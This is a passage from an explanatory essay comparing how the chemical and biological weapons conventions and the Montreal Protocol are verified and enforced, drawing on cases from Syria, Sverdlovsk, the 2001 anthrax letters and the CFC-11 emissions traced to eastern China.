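In 2011 the other members voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the late countries continue under closer reporting rules. This was probably sensible, because punishing governments that were visibly destroying their weapons would not have sped up the work.

The figure of 72,304 tonnes does not include weapons that governments hid or that armies left in other countries. Japanese forces abandoned large numbers of chemical weapons in China during the Second World War. *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports China's complaint that Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying them and may miss another in 2027.

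### Syria after it joined

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria joined the convention the next month to avert American air strikes (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had taken them out of the country by June 2014, during the civil war.

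The attacks continued. Syrian forces dropped chlorine from helicopters, and in April 2017 sarin killed about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A year later chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, according to Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria's air force for deadly chlorine attack* (2023).

At first the OPCW's inspectors could report that somebody had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. A joint team with the United Nations was responsible for naming the attackers until November 2017, when Russia, an ally of President Bashar al-Assad, vetoed its renewal. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, and its Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later. The team looks for "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone carried out an attack, and leaves member governments to decide whether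 Syria broke the convention.

The OPCW (2026) report on a 2016 attack in Kafr Zeita shows the work an investigation can involve. Investigators assessed 53 witness statements and more than 15,600 files. They tested the remains of a gas cylinder, partly to check whether someone had staged the scene. They concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder, releasing chlorine that injured 35 people they could name and affected dozens more. This was the team's fifth report. The five reports cover seven attacks, and the team attributes six to the Syrian air force and one to the Islamic State group.

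These findings had little effect on Assad. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, three years after the Douma attack. Force or binding sanctions would have needed approval from the Security Council, where Russia had a veto.

Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta. Syria regained its rights in July, and in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that these bombs were empty. It adds that 19 of the 26 problems inspectors had found in Syria's declaration remain unresolved, and that as many as 100 places may need a visit. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff that he doubts the declaration can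 ever be completely accurate. Israeli air strikes on suspected weapons sites have probably destroyed some of the evidence.

The OPCW had never accepted Assad's declaration as complete, but its inspectors lacked access and governments could not agree on a serious penalty. Even so, the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons probably saved many lives. Most of the later attacks used chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin. Syria could keep chlorine because it needed it to treat drinking water.

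### Novichok and the limits of a list

In March 2018 someone put a nerve agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived, but Dawn Sturgess died that July after using a perfume bottle that contained the poison. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the substance, one of the Novichok nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The OPCW had certified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile five months before the attack.

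The general purpose criterion already made Novichok agents illegal as weapons, but they were not on the schedules, so the detailed rules on declarations and transfers did not apply to them. In November 2019 the members agreed by consensus to add the agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the convention took effect. Russia accepted this after the members also adopted a Russian proposal.

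The additions took effect in June 2020. Two months later the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill, and OPCW tests found a related nerve agent that was still not on the list. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero says that epibatidine, a toxin also missing from the schedules, very probably killed him in 2024. A longer list helps customs officers and companies, but a government with its own laboratory can choose an unlisted chemical, though the ban by purpose still covers it.

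### What Aum Shinrikyo could and could not do

On 20 March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. They killed 13 people and injured thousands. The group had also killed seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto the year before.

Few non-state actors have had Aum's advantages. The group had thousands of followers, trained chemists and a fortune that some estimates put at up to $1 billion. It bought chemicals through its own companies and built a factory on its own land. Police were slow to investigate a religious organisation, even after they found traces of sarin by-products near its compound in late 1994.

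Aum still could not make sarin on the scale it wanted. It rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid, and it used a poor-quality batch and a crude way of releasing it. The Syrian army, with factories and rockets, killed about a hundred times as many people in Ghouta. Aum's money and scientific training did not make up for its lack of a state's experience in producing and delivering the weapon, although a better batch in the same trains would have killed many more people.

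The convention had not yet taken effect, and its inspectors would probably have missed Aum's factory anyway, since the group would not have declared it. Export controls did not stop the group because it bought its ingredients at home. The convention helps more in such a case by requiring every member to make these weapons a crime for people on its territory, which gives police a reason to act before an attack. Japan passed such a law within weeks of the attack.

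### Did the inspectors make a difference?

Sceptics argue that armies gave up chemical weapons because they no longer had much use for them. Gas caused only about 1 per cent of military deaths in the First World War. Masks and protective suits reduce its effect on trained soldiers, a change of wind can blow it back, and modern armies have more precise ways to kill. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature. By contrast, Assad, who was fighting rebels and civilians with little protection, kept some of his chemical weapons.

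A country that wants to get rid of a weapon may still not trust a rival to do the same. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons, but that agreement never took effect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States and Russia destroyed everything they declared while international inspectors watched. Inspection also made it easier for foreign governments to help pay for Russia's work. The United States spent about $1 billion on one Russian destruction plant.

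India is perhaps the best evidence that the convention itself mattered. In 1992 India and Pakistan jointly declared that neither had chemical weapons. But when India had to declare its stocks to the OPCW in 1997, it admitted to having about 1,000 tonnes, which it had destroyed by 2009. Fading military interest does not explain the timing of that admission. The United States probably decided to disarm mostly because its military had lost interest in the weapons, and the convention's main contribution there was to give other countries proof that it had disarmed.

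The evidence on industry inspections is weaker, since nobody can count the diversions they deterred. Trapp, who worked for the OPCW for 13 years, thinks it handled violations well until the attacks in Syria. But most of the earlier problems involved governments that were late or disorganised rather than determined to cheat.

### Tear gas in Ukraine and the position in 2026

The most serious current dispute concerns Ukraine. The Ukrainian government says Russian forces have used munitions containing tear gas or other toxic chemicals more than 14,000 times since 2022. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that soldiers needed medical care in 3,000 of these incidents. Tear gas rarely kills by itself, but it can drive soldiers out of a trench and into gunfire. Soldiers also cannot tell at once whether the gas is a deadlier chemical, and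 their side may retaliate with one.

In November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation of a September 2024 attack in which a drone dropped a gas grenade on Ukrainian troops. OPCW-approved laboratories found tear gas in samples from the scene. Investigators traced the type of grenade to a Russian state factory, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. Russia denies using banned weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that Russia's envoy said the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. That objection concerns the evidence linking the grenade to Russian troops, not the laboratory results.

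The OPCW helped with the investigation and confirmed that Ukraine's procedures met its standards, but it has not itself named the attacker. It can identify attackers on its own initiative only in Syria, under a power its members gave it in 2018. Elsewhere, it can lend experts to a member investigating an attack on its own territory. On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

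Britain supports that step and is also worried by reports of chemical attacks in Sudan, whose government has yet to share the findings of its own investigation. The OPCW's revised budget for 2027 again pays for 241 industry inspections, and members can reform the wider inspection system at a review conference in 2028. More routine inspections will not establish who used gas on the battlefield in Ukraine. The OPCW's members could give it a mandate to do that, as they did for Syria. Russia could not veto the mandate, but it could still veto any binding penalty in the UN Security Council.

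## Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, 22 years before the Chemical Weapons Convention, and has no inspectors. It covers living agents, such as bacteria and viruses, and toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

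### What members promise, and who checks

Members promise never to develop, make, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, to destroy any they have, and not to help anyone else get them. As with chemical weapons, the ban depends on purpose. A company may grow anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine, but not to make a bomb. The convention sets no numerical limit on anthrax stocks and doesn't mention research.

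The convention has 189 members, almost as many as the chemical ban, but no organisation to carry it out. A support unit of four people in the UN's Geneva office arranges meetings and collects reports. The OPCW, which carries out the chemical ban, had about 500 staff in 2018 (UN News, *Terrorists potentially target millions in makeshift biological weapons ‘laboratories’, UN forum hears*, 2018). In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the biological convention's annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The convention's members have since paid for a fourth employee and more meetings. By comparison, the OPCW's budget for 2026 is €82.9 million (OPCW, 2025).

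Members are supposed to report every year on their defence research, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, but nobody checks whether the reports are true. By September 2025, 108 members had submitted reports for that year.

A treaty member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were working on biological weapons. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate a suspected attack, but he has to borrow them from governments, and they have no authority to search for a secret factory.

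### The Soviet programme

President Nixon renounced US biological weapons in November 1969, before the convention existed, and the army had destroyed its stocks by the time the convention took effect. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme.

In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and the older military laboratories came to employ tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, and tried to breed or engineer antibiotic-resistant strains. Ken Alibek, who ran a Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, later said that in wartime the plant could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year.

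Some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the American renunciation was a trick. Leading biologists also told the government that genetic engineering, then a new field, would produce better weapons. Signing the convention seems to have affected how the Soviet Union hid its programme more than whether it had one. Because the convention had no inspectors, the Soviet Union could hide the programme by presenting its facilities as civilian.

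### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. The United States publicly suggested in March 1980 that the anthrax had escaped from a military laboratory, but it could not prove this. Anthrax occurred naturally in the region's livestock. When Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation to American scientists in 1988, many found it plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged Nixon to renounce biological weapons.

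Autopsies could help distinguish the two explanations, because anthrax from meat mainly damages the gut, while inhaled spores cause bleeding in the chest. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies. In 1993 they and American colleagues published the evidence, which pointed to inhalation.

By then President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged that the military was responsible, and Meselson had taken a team to the city. The team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died, and asked relatives and survivors where each had been in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that began at a military compound and ran about 4 km to the south. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on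 2 April, and bad meat would not have produced cases concentrated along the wind's path.

Meselson's team published its results in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak. An outside doctor with access to the bodies and hospital records could probably have rejected the meat story within weeks, but the convention gave nobody a right to that access.

Defectors revealed the size of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described work that Western intelligence agencies had badly underestimated. Alibek, by then Biopreparat's second-in-command, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

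### Inspections that stopped at the military sites

After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to let their experts in. In January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. The team found far more production equipment than civilian work seemed to need, and a chamber built for explosive tests with germs. Its hosts insisted that all the work was defensive.

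Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work in April 1992. In September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their non-military biological sites to one another, with military sites to follow. Western experts visited several Russian plants over the next two years. Russian experts visited American and British sites, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer, and claimed to find signs of weapons work there too.

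Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits had ended by the mid-1990s. David Kelly, a British inspector on the visits, concluded that they had failed in their main aim of showing that the Russian programme was over. The American government still judges that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

These visits are mixed evidence about how well inspection works. Experienced visitors quickly recognised equipment that did not fit the official story. But they could go only where the Russian government let them, and it became less willing to grant access as the army regained influence and Western pressure eased.

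### The protocol the United States rejected

From 1995 to 2001 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. The final draft, about 200 pages long, would have created an organisation like the OPCW, required governments to declare defence programmes and certain laboratories and factories, and allowed up to about 120 visits a year. Members could also have asked for an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.

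On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft. He said it would do little to catch cheats and would expose secrets from American defence laboratories and drug companies. The US government also worried about pressure to relax its export controls. Other governments did not want to go ahead without the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference then under way adjourned for a year.

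The American objection rested partly on a technical difference between germs and bomb material. Nuclear inspectors can compare a plant's stock of uranium with what should be there, because uranium doesn't multiply. A bacterial culture that doubles every hour grows about a millionfold in 20 hours if it has enough nutrients. A government could destroy all but one vial of its stock before a visit and regrow the rest afterwards. The factory can also be small, and the same steel tanks can make vaccines, animal feed or weapons.

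Project Bacchus, which began in 1999, showed how easy it might be to hide a biological weapons plant. A Pentagon agency bought ordinary commercial equipment, built a small germ factory in Nevada for about $1.6 million, and used it to make harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

People who think inspection can work often point to Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors looked for biological weapons that Iraq said it had never made. They tracked the nutrients used to grow bacteria, because they could not count the bacteria themselves. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988. Its hospitals needed perhaps 200 kg a year, and about 17 tonnes were missing.

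Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents, when it could no longer explain the gap in its account. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month, it admitted that it had put them in bombs and missiles. Iraq had disguised one of its main production plants as an animal feed factory.

The Iraqi case weakens the claim that biological programmes leave nothing to measure, at least for programmes large enough to supply an army. A programme that wanted only a few kilograms of anthrax would not need tonnes of growth medium. The inspectors in Iraq also had much greater powers than any treaty would provide, because the country had just lost a war, and they still needed four years.

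Supporters also argue that inspection can be useful without being certain to catch a violator, because a government that faces even a modest risk of exposure has to hide more, trust fewer people and build less. But inspections can also cast suspicion on innocent sites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one site in 1,000 is making weapons, and that a visit raises suspicion at 80 per cent of guilty sites and 5 per cent of innocent ones. Visits to all 1,000 would cast suspicion on about 51 sites, of which at most one would be guilty.

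Now suppose that a defector's report or trade records first narrow the search to a group of sites, a quarter of which are breaking the ban. When the same visit raises suspicion at one of these sites, the suspicion will be correct about 84 per cent of the time. Inspections that follow up other evidence therefore look far more valuable than random ones. The 2001 draft allowed for both, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never used their right to demand an inspection of a suspected site, and there is no obvious reason to think they would be more willing to do so over biological weapons.

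### Anthrax from inside a defence programme

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. Another 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost over $200 million, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

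Investigators first focused on the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who later received a settlement worth $5.8 million. In 2010 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent the letters alone. He had spent much of his career developing anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick, the US Army's biodefence centre in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the case. The spores in the letters shared several rare mutations with those in a flask in his care, but many other people had access to material from it. In 2011 a panel of the National Research Council found the genetic evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusion but not enough to prove where the spores came from.

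If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted specialist whose job was to protect people from anthrax. Export controls and DNA screening would not have stopped him, because he already had what he needed. Treaty inspectors would almost certainly have missed the theft, because an employee could take a trace of bacteria and grow more without leaving a noticeable gap in the laboratory's records.

Vaccine developers need access to live germs to test their products. After the letters, the US government greatly increased its spending on biodefence, built more high-security laboratories and trained more people to work in them. Better vaccines and drugs reduce the damage from an attack, but a larger workforce includes more potential attackers. The government tightened background checks in response. Ivins had held a security clearance for years, despite a history of mental illness that, according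 to a later review, should have disqualified him.

Defensive research can also look like weapons work to another country. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed Project Bacchus and a CIA project that had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials said both were defensive and therefore legal. The United States had not declared either project in its annual reports under the convention, and it is unlikely to have accepted the same explanation for a secret Russian plant.

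### What the ban may have achieved

Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's support unit, told UN News that no state claims to need biological weapons. Several states, by contrast, openly defend having nuclear weapons. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the convention's meetings for CBW Events, points out in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons never spread as widely as many people had feared, and he gives the convention much of the credit.

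It is hard to establish how much credit the treaty deserves. Nixon renounced biological weapons before there was a treaty, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. Biological weapons work slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, so armies might have avoided them even without a ban.

The convention also failed to stop some governments that wanted biological weapons. South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s while it was a member, and Iraq ran one after signing the convention but before ratifying it. These governments and the Soviet Union hid their work, which suggests that they expected exposure to harm them. This is evidence that the weapons carried a stigma, but the stigma encouraged secrecy at least as much as restraint.

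The convention requires members to prohibit biological weapons on their own territory, and the effect of these national criminal laws is easier to see in individual cases. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with links to white-supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors had to charge him with fraud. The next year Congress tightened the rules on transfers of dangerous germs. In 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who had made the toxin ricin, after a foreign intelligence service noticed his purchases of castor beans. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison, partly for making a biological weapon, although he had not attacked anyone.

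UN Security Council Resolution 1540 extended the duty to pass laws against biological weapons to countries outside the Biological Weapons Convention. Almost every government has since reported on its laws at least once to the committee that oversees the resolution. But the committee has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. It mostly counts laws, which is a poor measure of whether governments enforce them. Nobody has measured how many attacks the laws have prevented.

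### The talks in Geneva

In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. The group also covers annual reporting, help for attacked countries, and new bodies for scientific advice and technical cooperation. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

The group failed to finish its report in December 2025. At the annual meeting the following week, members could not agree on the meeting's rules of procedure or programme of work, as the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records. The meeting closed after one day instead of three. CBW Events reports that none of the delegations that spoke gave open support to Russia's position in the dispute.

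By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates how close they are to a deal, because agreement on each passage lapses if they reject the whole text. Iran and Russia have raised the main objections in recent sessions. Members also disagree about sanctions and export controls. Some want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful use, while others insist on their right to refuse sales, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

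The delegates had settled almost all of a passage on what future verification talks might cover, so the report will not send inspectors anywhere even if they adopt it. The proposed scientific body may matter sooner. The group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened the August session by mentioning new viruses that researchers had designed with AI. Hindustan Times describes one such study, in which the viruses infect only bacteria. The convention has no standing group of scientists to tell members what work like this means for the ban.

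In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI verification system for the convention. *The Invisible Inspectors*, an enthusiastic essay in the partisan newsletter Malone News, describes software that could search DNA databases, scientific papers, equipment purchases and financial records for signs of a secret programme.

Purchase records helped to expose Iraq's programme, and software could search far more of them than people can. But a government hiding a programme would keep its results out of public databases, and few confirmed programmes exist to test the software on. The software would also raise false suspicions, as described above, on a larger scale. At best it could suggest where inspectors should look, and the convention gives nobody the right to go there. In August American delegates questioned the words "legally-binding"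 in the draft's section on verification, so the American government may not want to create that right.

The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Members will then meet from 14 to 16 December to set the dates of the 2027 review conference, which would decide what to do with the group's report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better, and he suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The protocol would provide a basis for investigating attacks, but it bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would not help anyone find a programme like Biopreparat.

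## Ozone-destroying chemicals: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 addresses unintended damage to the ozone layer. Its members agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible, which manufacturers were using in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Bostrom would call this a Type-2b danger, in which many small harms add up. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the protocol has no permanent inspectors, but it has largely met its aim.

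### How a refrigerant destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers adopted them from the 1930s because they are neither flammable nor very toxic, unlike earlier refrigerants such as ammonia. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each atom then takes part in two reactions:

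Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine atom to start again. One atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. Bromine, which comes from chemicals in some fire extinguishers, has a similar effect.

Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica in spring. NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and weather, explains that a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, and clouds form in that air. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine into forms that attack ozone once sunlight returns.

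The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans four years later. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused this loss.

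### The treaty's working parts

The protocol limits how much of each chemical a country may produce and consume. Governments could never count leaks from millions of refrigerators, so the treaty defines consumption by a sum that they can check at factories and ports:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The original Montreal Protocol required richer countries to halve their CFC consumption from 1986 levels by the late 1990s. In 1990 the members replaced this target with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

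A procedure called adjustment let them act this quickly. Members can meet and tighten the phase-out schedule for a chemical already on the treaty's list, and the change binds all of them about six months after they receive formal notice. They try for consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both the richer and the developing countries. By comparison, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 22 years to make the first change to its lists of controlled chemicals.

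Adding a chemical to the protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By July 2026, 173 members had ratified the amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

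Developing countries that used small amounts of the chemicals got about ten extra years for each step of the phase-out, so their deadline for ending CFC use was 2010. Since the early 1990s the Multilateral Fund, which richer members pay into, has covered the added cost of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. China and India joined the protocol only after governments had agreed to create the fund.

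The fund is now short of money. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million is unspent money from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The trade publication Refindustry reports that the treaty's expert panel had estimated the fund would need $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion, so the agreed amount covers 40 to 54 per cent of the estimated need.

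The treaty also restricts trade with countries that have not joined. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Another ban covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it complied with the treaty's limits.

Members report their figures every year, and a committee deals with countries that miss their targets. When Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet the 1996 deadline, the other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors later paid to close its CFC factories. Russia stopped making CFCs by the end of 2000. This use of both penalties and aid fits Hoffman and colleagues' finding on enforcement.

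### How a trade ban changes the choice

A country that gives up CFCs pays the full cost but shares the benefit with every other country. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that trade restrictions changed this incentive once enough countries had joined the Montreal Protocol. The example below follows his reasoning but uses invented numbers.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 6 and provides a benefit of 2 to each of the ten, itself included. If all ten join a treaty to give up CFCs, each ends up with 10 × 2 − 6 = 14. But joining costs a country 6 and brings it only 2 in return, so without a trade ban no country joins, because each is better off by 4 if it stays out, whatever the others do.

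Now suppose that members and non-members stop trading the chemicals and products containing them, and that each country loses 1 for every country it can no longer trade with.

| Other countries that have joined | No trade ban: join | No trade ban: stay out | Trade ban: join | Trade ban: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | −4 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
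| 9 | 14 | 18 | 14 | 9 |

When seven others have joined, a country that joins gets 8 × 2 = 16 in benefits, pays 6 and loses 2 in trade with the two outsiders, which leaves 8. If it stays out, it gets 14 in benefits and loses 7 in trade, which leaves 7. Joining is therefore the better choice once at least seven others have joined. When all ten are in, no country loses trade to the ban, because there are no outsiders.

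When the treaty has only a few members, the trade ban makes joining even less attractive than it would be without a ban, because a country that joins early cuts itself off from most of its trading partners. The Montreal negotiators reduced this risk by having the treaty take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. With a similar rule in the example, setting a minimum of eight members, no country would have to go first alone.

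South Korea seems to fit Barrett's account. It had been expanding its CFC production, but it also exported goods that the ban would have affected, and it joined in 1992. For most developing countries, the effects of the trade ban and the fund are difficult to separate, since both influenced their choice in the same years. Every country has now ratified the protocol.

### What has happened to the ozone layer

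Members have phased out 99.5 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to Meg Seki, who heads the Ozone Secretariat. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly, because CFC-11, a common foam-blowing chemical, lasts about 50 years there and some other CFCs last longer. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066* reports that chlorine had fallen only 11.5 per cent from its 1993 peak by the time of the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment.

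That assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stayed the same, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The panel's full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

The ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of whether the Montreal Protocol is working. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, with peak ozone loss more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average, according to the World Meteorological Organization (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, covering an average of 25 million square kilometres at the season's height. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. Paul Newman of the University of Maryland, the longtime leader of NASA's ozone research team, estimates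 that the hole could have been about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

Scientists can estimate what the Montreal Protocol prevented because they understand the chemistry well. In 2009 a team led by Newman simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. The simulation probably overstates what the treaty achieved, since some governments would surely have acted as the damage grew. Even so, the evidence for the treaty's effect is much better than the evidence for most arms treaties.

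A remaining weakness is the exemption for feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that the exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent of feedstocks would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years (range 6 to 11). The protocol's members discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but postponed a decision (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025).

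### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 for ordinary uses. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking it, but those leaks should have shrunk. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012.

They worked this out from the amount of CFC-11 in the air. Sunlight destroys a known share of it each year, so emissions must equal the amount destroyed minus the fall in the total. Suppose, in round figures, that the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes and loses a fiftieth, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by 45,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 55,000 tonnes, and if it falls by only 32,000, they must have been 68,000.

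A change in air circulation could also have slowed the decline in CFC-11. But the Northern Hemisphere's excess of the gas over the Southern Hemisphere had grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 also tended to contain other industrial gases from East Asia.

To narrow the search, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. These stations record spikes when the wind brings polluted air, which weather models can trace to its source. In 2019 the team reported that eastern China's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

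Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had approached Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese officials inspected more than a thousand firms and closed some illegal plants, though they reported finding far less CFC-11 than the measurements implied. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise, and eastern China accounted for much of the drop.

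Scientists could detect the emissions because CFC-11 has no natural source, lasts for decades and spreads around the world. The stations had decades of records, so scientists could recognise a change, and they did not need China's permission to measure air that had blown out to sea. The complete phase-out also helped, because legal production might otherwise have explained a rise.

The method works poorly where there are no stations, which is one reason nobody has located the rest of the rise. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them. They also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade. Atmospheric measurements have since revealed a similar gap between reported and actual emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas. The members responded by encouraging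 countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more research.

### Was this an easy problem?

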